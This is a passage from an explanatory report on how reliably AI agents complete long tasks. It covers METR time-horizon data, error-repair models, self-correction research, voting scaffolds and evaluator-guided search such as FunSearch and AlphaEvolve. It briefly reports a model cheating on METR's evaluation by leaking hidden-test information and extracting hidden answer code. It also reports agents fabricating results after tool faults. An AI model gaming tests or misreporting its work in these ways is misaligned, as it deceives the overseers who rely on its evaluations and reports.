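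Zhao proves more generally that whenever β is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant error rates can produce METR's curve exactly. The curve is also compatible with error rates that rise during a task, so a single set of success rates, however large, is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

In METR's data, an agent that attempts the same task several times usually either succeeds every time or fails every time. If errors struck at random and every task of a given length were equally hard, mixed results would be more common. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas their baseline model, which treats runs as independent, predicted about 60%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

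Repeating a task also allows a sharper test of the half-life model. If the error rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a task four times in a row as to complete one task four times as long. The ordinary 50% horizon should therefore be four times the length at which four runs all succeed half the time, even if tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon was only about 2.4 times that length.

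One possible explanation is that error rates rise during a task, as they did in Sinha's experiment. Zhao's analysis tentatively supports this for all five of the strongest models in the older release of METR's data. In the newer release, nine of ten strong models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The data would also fit another explanation, that a task's difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time it takes a person. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

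The simple formula is therefore a useful starting point, but it describes individual runs poorly because their results depend more on the task and less on luck than it implies. Whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks is still an open question, which Chen and colleagues list among the most consequential unsolved problems in their survey of 1,547 papers.

### The trend since 2023

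Time horizons have grown quickly by any of these accounts. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as LeCun's talk, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. That is about 400 times as long, though the tasks differ.

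They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. In METR's original study, published in March 2025, the doubling time was seven months. If the half-life model were right, a horizon ten times as long would mean one-tenth the chance of failure per minute of human work.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

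Long horizons are particularly hard to measure because there are few long tasks. The set METR used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set unreliable, which is one reason for the harder tasks in November.

Cotra's forecasts show how much this uncertainty can matter. In January 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, but the comparison is rough because the tasks had changed.

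Equal steps on METR's time-horizon chart don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The largest gap is between METR's tasks and other kinds of work. METR (2026) reported in a note on the method's limits that horizons for computer work that requires reading the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the overall quality of the work. The November results also showed weaker performance on tasks that call for judgement,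 as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

### How reliable an agent needs to be

A 50% success rate is easy to measure, but few people need exactly that rate. A company that lets an agent change its billing system may want 99%, while someone with a harmful project who can tolerate repeated failure may be content with 10%.

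For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the half-life model predicts a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes and a 10% horizon of 90 hours. With k at 0.6, they become less than a minute and a half and about 200 hours, respectively. These figures are extrapolations, and the high-reliability ones are especially doubtful. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and that the data don't show which curve to prefer.

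On either curve, the competence reply is stronger for an agent that has to succeed every time than for one that has to succeed only once. Repeated attempts may help an attacker less than these figures suggest, though. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. But a 10% success rate can also mean that the agent always completes one task in ten and always fails the other nine, in which case retrying a failed task doesn't help.

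## How an agent plans, notices mistakes and recovers

An agent can complete longer runs without making fewer mistakes if it repairs more of them. Suppose it makes a mistake that could ruin the run at a fraction e of its steps, and catches and fixes a fraction r of those mistakes in time. Its per-step error rate is then e(1 − r). With e = 0.01 and no repairs, the pⁿ formula gives a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. With r = 0.9, the per-step error rate falls to 0.001 and the chance rises to about 90%.

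An agent that fixes a fraction r of its mistakes can complete runs about 1/(1 − r) times as long as it could without repair. Fixing 90% of mistakes makes the runs ten times as long, and fixing 95% makes them twenty times as long. The competence reply therefore depends as much on how well an agent repairs its work as on how good its first attempts are.

### What a repair involves

Suppose the agent replacing the date library introduces a bug in the billing module. To repair it, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the line responsible and write a correct replacement. Sometimes the bug has no local fix, perhaps because another program still needs the old library, so the agent has to change its plan. If noticing, locating and correcting each succeed 90% of the time, r is only 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the chance of completing 100 steps is 76%.

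Checking can also introduce errors, because an agent may replace a correct step with a wrong one. If this happens to a fraction b of correct steps, the per-step error becomes e(1 − r) + (1 − e)b. With e = 0.01, r = 0.9 and b = 0.01, that is about 0.011, slightly worse than the 0.01 without checking. For checking to reduce errors overall, an accurate agent must raise very few false alarms, because nearly all the steps it checks are already correct.

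Some mistakes can't be repaired, so an agent has to check for them before it acts. It can undo an edit to a program, but it can't recall an email or restore customer records that it has overwritten without a backup. If 5% of mistakes are irreversible, the share it repairs (r) can't exceed 0.95. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step (e = 0.01), an agent that repaired all its reversible mistakes would have about a 50% chance of completing 1,400 steps without an irreversible one.

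### Failures without an error message

Agents usually notice a failure when a tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and sabotaged one tool call in most runs. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. The second figure probably overstates how often they detected the wrong value, because they also reported a problem in about 27% of trials where the call had worked.

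Kraishan then told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. This made no measurable difference. None of the six models was a leading model of 2026, and an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it was counted as missing it.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASIWorld*, saw a similar pattern with stronger models and much longer runs. They had 14 models play a shared survival game for seven hours, each with Claude Code as its scaffold. Each model controlled a character that had to eat, make equipment, build a shelter and explore dungeons, and the game rejected impossible actions with a message. Every agent whose character was starving found food, and every agent that tried to build on unsuitable ground eventually found a valid site. One of them, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, received 468 rejections along the way, so recovery can be very inefficient.

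The agents did worse when no message prompted them. Five completed the game's most visible building goal, a shelter of 37 pieces with a progress counter. The same page of the guide also described a door lock that required two pieces of wood and one stone. Three of the five installed it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra turned to other activities as soon as the counter was full. Twelve of the 14 agents never filled more than two of their five equipment slots, and most got no further than the first dungeon floor.

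This was a single run, and the agents were told to play the game, not to complete everything in it, so an unlocked door might have been deliberate. Still, the agents relied partly on the game's messages to detect problems, and they were less dependable when they had to notice a gap themselves.

An agent that doesn't notice a tool fault can make up an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of runs with faulty tools. In 6 to 26%, they confidently gave a specific result they had never obtained. These failures began when an agent accepted bad data as soon as it received the data, before retrying anything, so a scaffold that retries after errors would not have helped.

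Ordinary software tests don't reliably catch these failures either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that has run about 40 scheduled jobs since March 2026, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. A person reading the output caught about 70% of its silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most of them. In the most dangerous cases, the model had turned an error into fluent text that looked like a normal result.

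### Whether a model can correct its own work

Early work on self-correction in agents was promising. In *Reflexion* (2023), the environment signals when an attempt has failed, so the model does not have to discover this itself. The model then writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on the household-chores game by 22 percentage points, and it also improved question answering and programming.

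Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to improve their reasoning without such outside feedback. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that these attempts could even make answers worse. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) found more specifically that models had trouble finding a mistake but could correct it when told where it was.

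In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three models, all old by 2026, on 500 of the harder problems from a collection of grade-school mathematics, measuring error detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 solved 66% of the problems and fixed 26.8% of its errors when asked to check its work. DeepSeek, the strongest model, solved 94% but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Most of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, whereas DeepSeek more often misread the problem or reasoned badly. Chen and colleagues infer that self-correction could get worse as models improve.

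The evidence for such a trend is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and fixed five, so the 95% confidence interval for its repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes GPT-3.5's rate. The models also classified their own errors, a task that requires the ability being measured. Even with its lower repair rate, DeepSeek would be more reliable after one round of correction, with wrong answers on 5% of the problems compared with about 25% for GPT-3.5. Both figures assume that checking doesn't turn any correct answers into wrong ones, which Li did not test.

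Li's results better support the idea that detection and correction are different abilities. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 29% when asked to verify and fix them. Working through a problem again can evidently produce the right answer even if the model can't identify the mistake. Wrong guesses about where an error is can make correction worse. When Li had the models guess where their errors were and work from the guess, the correction rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude, although DeepSeek fixed eight errors instead of five.

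Some of the ability a model seems to lack is present but inactive. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models corrected an error when it was presented as someone else's, but often missed the same error in their own output. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error prompted some corrections. A scaffold can add such a word, or show the model its own work in a new prompt as if another person had written it.

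Further training can also teach a model to check its work. *Logic-RL* (2025) rewarded models for correct answers to logic puzzles. The models began to express doubt, re-check earlier steps and go back to try other possibilities. The training worked about equally well on a base model and one that already followed instructions. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) reports the same behaviours in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after reinforcement learning without any examples of self-correction.

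*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compared a small reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning on physics problems. The total backtracking barely changed, but more of it occurred on problems the model could solve and less in futile loops. The training seems to have improved the model's judgement about when to reconsider.

So the pessimistic finding of 2023 applies mainly to models without this kind of training. But a model that has learned to check its own reasoning may still trust bad data from outside sources. In Kraishan's experiment, models trained to reason at length treated tool failures as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

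### Plans that leave no way back

An agent can write a plan for the whole job first, or choose one action at a time, as in ReAct. Planning ahead is efficient when the surroundings are predictable. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on data-handling tasks in which some agents wrote a full plan and revised it only when necessary. These agents were as accurate as agents that reconsidered after every action, and used between a third and half as many tokens. In less predictable surroundings, an agent that plans before looking around is more likely to include steps it can't carry out.

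In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied where plans fail. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks. As tasks got longer, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, and the sharp drop came at a different point in each setting. Another model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40.

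Errors in dividing a task into parts were especially damaging. They often came early, affected everything that followed and made fixable mistakes permanent. For example, one agent that was moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished transferring the data. When the transfer failed, it had nothing to restore. Deleting an old backup can be a normal part of such a job, so the step was wrong only because it came too early.

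The repair formula doesn't account for this kind of failure because it treats mistakes as separate events. Deleting the backup did no immediate harm, but it lowered r for every later step. Wang and colleagues conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their data aren't enough to confirm or refute this, because they compared models of roughly one generation, and agents' time horizons have grown many times over since then.

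A scaffold can catch some bad plans by checking them before the agent acts. Albayaydh and colleagues describe results from a test that asks for travel itineraries satisfying many constraints at once. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10%. Combining reasoning models with external verifiers and critics raised the rate to about 65%. A program can check a budget or a date because someone has written the constraint down, but it is harder to list in advance everything that could go wrong while moving a database.

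Changing a plan is also harder than retrying a step. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as an undisturbed run by the same model. Two undisturbed runs agreed 63.3% of the time. After a timeout or a renamed parameter, the figure was still about 59%. It fell to 39.9% when a tool became unavailable, the one fault that a retry couldn't fix. The reasoning models changed their next action more often than their counterparts but recovered no more often. Training on failures may help more. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which raised agents' recovery from tool errors from about 24% to 90% by training them on runs with such errors.

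### Voting on a million steps

A scaffold can also prevent mistakes without analyzing them, by asking the model the same question several times and taking a vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

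The MAKER system uses a separate set of model calls for every move. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then goes on to the next move.

Suppose each sample is right with probability p, and that all wrong samples give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer's lead then rises and falls like a gambler's winnings, and it reaches k before the wrong answer does with probability

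1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

When p is 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of a million correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

The improvement takes few extra samples. With a model this accurate, a step needs only slightly more than k samples on average, so going from k = 3 to k = 4 adds about a third more. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

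In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and set k to 3. The system got every move right. It also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a model that gets a step wrong once is no more likely to get it wrong again. This was nearly true for the Towers of Hanoi. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

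The method also assumes that someone knows how to divide the task into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues did this themselves and put a complete strategy in every prompt. They describe this as a test of execution rather than insight, and acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that a scaffold can get extremely reliable execution from a fallible model, but the model didn't have to plan anything.

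Comparing answers was also easy, because two correct answers to the same step were identical. But two good rewrites of a billing module may share hardly any lines, so counting exact matches wouldn't work. Where voting does apply, it has an important advantage over repair: it happens before the action, so it can catch mistakes before an irreversible step.

### When the majority is wrong

Voting makes errors more likely on any step where a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time. Suppose the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, and an answer wins once it leads by k votes. The right answer then wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. One such step can ruin a run even if every other step is easy.

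*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces of each colour, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the prompt contained the full strategy and the model made one move at a time. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle with a required lead of three votes and with the paper's method, also called LEAD.

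| Pieces of each colour | Moves | Success with voting | Success with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

A method that had worked for a million moves failed within 200. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 pieces of each colour, none with 15 and 96% with 16, so length did not cause the failure. The puzzle with 15 contained a step that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote among several models might do better than many votes from one.

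Most of o4-mini's errors were simple slips. It often chose the right move but left out a piece when writing down a long row of identical ones. LEAD reduces such errors by giving the model more context. If the first samples for a step disagree, the scaffold has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. It then takes a vote on what these longer answers imply for the current step. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

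On the larger puzzles with o4-mini, LEAD used four to five times as many tokens as voting. It also identifies hard steps by disagreement among its first samples, so it can miss an error they all share. Pushkin and Abbé barred the models from using tools. With tools, one line of code that counted the pieces would have detected the missing one, even if every sample agreed on the wrong board.

### What a scaffold can supply

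A check on the number of pieces works because a correct move never changes that number. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, applied the same idea to online databases. They found that 11 of 15 public research databases sometimes ignored part of a request and returned a plausible wrong answer without reporting an error, including, in the worst case, a count 691 times too large.

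Suppose an agent queries a database for the number of human tissue samples that come from the liver, but misnames the tissue filter. The database ignores the filter and returns the number of all human samples, say 250. The scaffold can then query the number of human samples that do *not* come from the liver. The two counts should add up to 250, but the database ignores the filter again and returns 250 for the second query too. This mismatch shows that the first count is unreliable, although it doesn't reveal the correct one.

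Dip and colleagues then tested ways to apply this proof, using seven openly available models and a test database containing faults of this kind.

| What the scaffold did | Wrong answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned it and allowed it to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the bad result | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

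A warning alone hardly helped, even though the models' stated confidence fell and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. When the scaffold controlled what happened to a bad result, the choice of model mattered much less. Wrong answers from three newer GPT-5.6 models also fell, from 70.2% to 0.5%.

The scaffold's checks reduced wrong answers mostly by stopping the agent from answering. When a quarter of the tasks had faults, the agent answered 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without the checks. The checks couldn't detect a fault that left the sums consistent. On new types of fault, they reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

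*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tries to help agents recover from errors by flagging suspicious results and suggesting tools that might be useful. This improved results for models from three providers, mainly on tasks that a fault would otherwise have blocked. But in Dip's tests, 72.2% of answers were still wrong, because the method's rules, learned from past results, rarely detected a wrong count.

A scaffold can therefore detect mistakes wherever someone can describe a correct result in code. It can also make backups, retry failed calls, hold votes and block an action until a check has passed. A failing test may identify the faulty line. The model still has to notice problems that nobody anticipated, work out a correction and find another approach when the original plan fails.

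This division helps a careful company more than someone with a harmful project, because the company gains a lot from an agent that stops and asks for help when a result looks wrong. A harmful project needs an agent that keeps going, and over a long run that agent will meet obstacles that nobody has written a check for. The competence reply is strongest in that case, but only while models remain poor at replanning.

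## How search with an evaluator goes beyond what the model can do alone

A scaffold can use checks to find correct answers as well as to stop mistakes. If a model solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, a scaffold can run hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes a check. The system then solves a problem that a single call to the model would almost always get wrong.

This requires an evaluator, which is anything that scores or accepts candidate outputs, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a simulator or another model. The simplest search samples independent answers until one passes. A more powerful search feeds the best answers so far back to the model:

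```
pool = [starting_program]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = pick high-scoring programs from pool
    candidate = sample(model, problem + parents)
    score = evaluate(candidate)
    if candidate is valid: add it to pool with its score
return the highest-scoring program in pool
```

The model writes variations, and the scaffold selects which ones to build on. This can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program needs ten separate improvements, and the model has a 10% chance of finding each one in an attempt. It would make all ten in a single attempt about once in 10 billion tries. If each improvement raises the evaluator's score and the scaffold keeps it, the system can find them one at a time in an average of 100 attempts. This advantage disappears if the score doesn't rise until all ten are in place.

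### How many attempts it takes

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500. Reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p attempts, so a problem that the model solves once in a million tries needs about 4.6 million. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

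In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of a model's attempts is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with test suites, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in one attempt and 56% in 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. Each attempt was a complete agent run, in which the model used tools to look through the code and edit it.

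Applying the formula to the average success rate gives a far too optimistic estimate. If every bug had p = 0.159, five attempts would fix 58% of them, but the real figure was 29.6%. As on METR's tasks, many failures were consistent rather than random, so retrying helped less. On many of the tasks that Brown and colleagues tested, coverage grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts raised coverage by a similar amount.

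Even so, several attempts with a cheap model could be better value than one with an expensive model. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek cost $10.80 for the whole collection. A single attempt per bug cost $39 with GPT-4o and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and both fixed fewer bugs than DeepSeek did (24% for GPT-4o and 26.7% for Claude).

The method also worked with pure predictors. Pythia-160M, a tiny base model, answered 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems correctly in one attempt, but gave at least one correct answer to 57% of them in 10,000 attempts. The 57% figure probably overstates its mathematical ability, because only the final answer had to be right and a model can sometimes guess it. Search also needs the model to have some ability to start with. On programming-contest problems, no Pythia model found a correct solution in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because the models' training data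 contained too little code.

### When wrong answers pass

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 10,000 answers was right. In another set of attempts at the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting can't pick out a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand samples.

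An evaluator that makes mistakes sets a limit that more sampling can't overcome. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct, called its precision, is

p / (p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose 1% of answers are correct, and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are correct. Sampling a million answers would not change that proportion.

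| Correct answers among the samples | Precision if 5% of wrong answers pass | If 1% pass | If 0.1% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

A strong evaluator can therefore partly make up for a weak model, and vice versa. But a weak model needs an extremely accurate evaluator, because almost all of its outputs are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this limit matters for real code. They had models write many solutions to short programming problems, kept those that passed the standard tests, and ran those solutions through a much more thorough set. For example, one solution that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

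Weaker models consistently produced more of these false passes across several model families. For some weaker models, solutions that passed the standard tests were correct less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling with those tests could close the gap.

Stroebl and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of the process, with figures from Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. A single attempt by the language model is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, or 56% overall. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the scaffold keeps sampling until a solution passes, the result is correct on 96% of easy tasks but only 37% of hard ones, or 72% overall. With a perfect evaluator, the same search would eventually solve every task.

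Solutions that pass the tests on later attempts are also less likely to be correct. If the first solution fails, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and most solutions that pass on hard tasks are wrong. It can therefore be best to stop early, even if the compute used for sampling is ignored. When the penalty for a false pass was four times the reward for a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared.

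These models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are right far more often. But a stronger model can also find ways to cheat that a weaker one would miss. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon METR measured for the model depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

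Evaluators also sometimes reject correct solutions. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected some solutions that the dataset listed as correct. This is usually less serious than accepting a wrong solution, because the scaffold can keep sampling until a correct one passes. Proof checkers come closest to the ideal evaluator for search because they don't accept invalid proofs, though they may fail to confirm a valid one within the time allowed.

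### FunSearch

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind used a search of this kind to make a mathematical discovery. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe their system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

Their best-known result concerns cap sets. Each list of eight digits, where every digit is 0, 1 or 2, can be treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. With 6,561 points, there are far too many possible collections to try them all.

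The researchers wrote most of the program. It ranked the points by priority and went down the ranking, adding every point that didn't complete a line. The model wrote only the short function that assigned the priorities. To score a function, the evaluator ran the program, checked that the result was a valid cap set and counted its points. Functions that crashed or took too long were thrown away.

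The prompts relied on text prediction. Each contained two earlier versions of the function, ordered from lower to higher score, followed by the header of a new version for the model to complete. When each version in a file improves on the last, the likely continuation is a further improvement. The model, Codey, had been trained to write code, and its weights stayed fixed during the search.

After roughly a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. It also found rules for packing items into bins that worked better than the usual ones.

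Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one because the search needed so many samples. They also found that the results weren't very sensitive to the choice of model, as long as its training had included enough code. But the results also depended on how the researchers set up the search. By having the model write a priority function, they reduced an open mathematical problem to a few lines of code that could be scored in moments.

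### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extended the method from one function to whole programs. The user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a cycle in which the system picks earlier programs from a database, prompts language models to modify them, compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct ones to the database. The system also keeps some variety in the database, for example by developing several groups of programs separately, because the best program so far isn't always the best starting point for the next improvement.

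*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this search to natural selection. The language model mutates the programs, and the evaluator determines which are fit enough to survive.

One of the first problems was matrix multiplication, which computers perform constantly in graphics and machine learning. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that searched for multiplication methods, and the evaluator counted how many multiplications each method needed. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of the 54 combinations of matrix sizes it tried and improved on it for 14.

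The most striking improvement was for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. Saving one multiplication matters because a computer can divide large matrices into blocks, divide those again, and save work at every level. The number of operations needed to multiply two N×N matrices then grows as about N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method.

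According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has also had practical uses, including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and improving compiled code. These tasks have little in common except that a computer can run a proposed solution and measure how well it works.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time, both on matrix multiplication and on a geometry problem about how many spheres can touch a central one. Results got worse when they stopped feeding earlier programs back into the prompts, when they left out background information about the problem, and when they used only a small language model. Both the search and the model therefore contributed. It makes sense that the model matters more here than in FunSearch, because there are many more ways to go wrong when rewriting a whole program than when completing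 one short function.

Other developers have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes one that can run on openly available models and that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. On six of nine, it beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, under matched settings and budgets, so differences between search programs can affect the result even then. These systems also make the method available to people without access to Google's models or its search program.

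### The matrix multiplication exponent

In August 2026, AlphaEvolve helped improve the upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent, ω, which researchers had been working on for decades. The exponent describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows as n gets very large. The standard method takes about n³ operations. Nobody knows the smallest possible exponent, but a series of proofs has brought the upper bound below 2.372. The methods behind these proofs are too cumbersome for practical use, so the interest is theoretical.

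In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) lowered the bound on the exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The change is in the fourth decimal place, but they note that it is similar in size to most improvements of the last 40 years.

The proof depends on solving a huge optimisation problem, and any solution that meets the constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω. People first reformulated the problem to run efficiently on graphics processors, which let them tackle a version with about 7 million variables instead of 25,000. They also wrote a new algorithm to solve it. These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

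They then had AlphaEvolve rewrite the algorithm. The evaluator ran each new version for about five hours on one processor and scored it by the resulting bound. Each version started from the best solution its parent program had found, so progress on the mathematical problem accumulated along with progress on the code. This last stage raised the total improvement to 0.000162 and accounted for about 40% of it.

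For the final proof, Dupont and colleagues used a separate program that recalculated everything with exact fractions and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could only make the bound worse. They didn't rely on the score because ordinary computer arithmetic involves rounding, and an optimiser might exploit the rounding errors to reach a false bound. They expect that much larger improvements will need new mathematical ideas rather than more search on the same problem.

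### What this means for the competence reply

FunSearch found a cap set that no mathematician had found, using Codey, a model chosen for speed. Anyone who judged the system's danger or usefulness by asking Codey once for a large cap set would have greatly underestimated it. A system that can make a million calls to a model and recognise a good result can be more competent than any single call.

This weakens the competence reply most when a short test of the model is meant to show what people could do with it. A model that fails a task in 99 of 100 attempts looks safe in that test, but someone with an accurate evaluator could get a success from it within a few hundred attempts. A weaker form of the reply remains correct, because the model still has to produce useful steps some of the time and the evaluator has to recognise them.

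Search can also do more than the voting used on the Towers of Hanoi, because an evaluator can select an answer that the model almost never gives.

### The evaluator as the goal

These searches pair a model with a scorer, and the combination optimises for the score even if the model has no preferences. Codey had no preference for larger cap sets, but the scaffold kept functions that led to larger sets and put them in later prompts, so the system as a whole moved toward larger sets.

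In 2012, Karnofsky described a tool that calculates which action A would maximise a parameter P. Today's text predictors don't do this by themselves, because they output likely text, and the most likely plan is seldom the one with the highest score. Adding search with an evaluator fills this gap, with the evaluator's score as P and the search calculating A.

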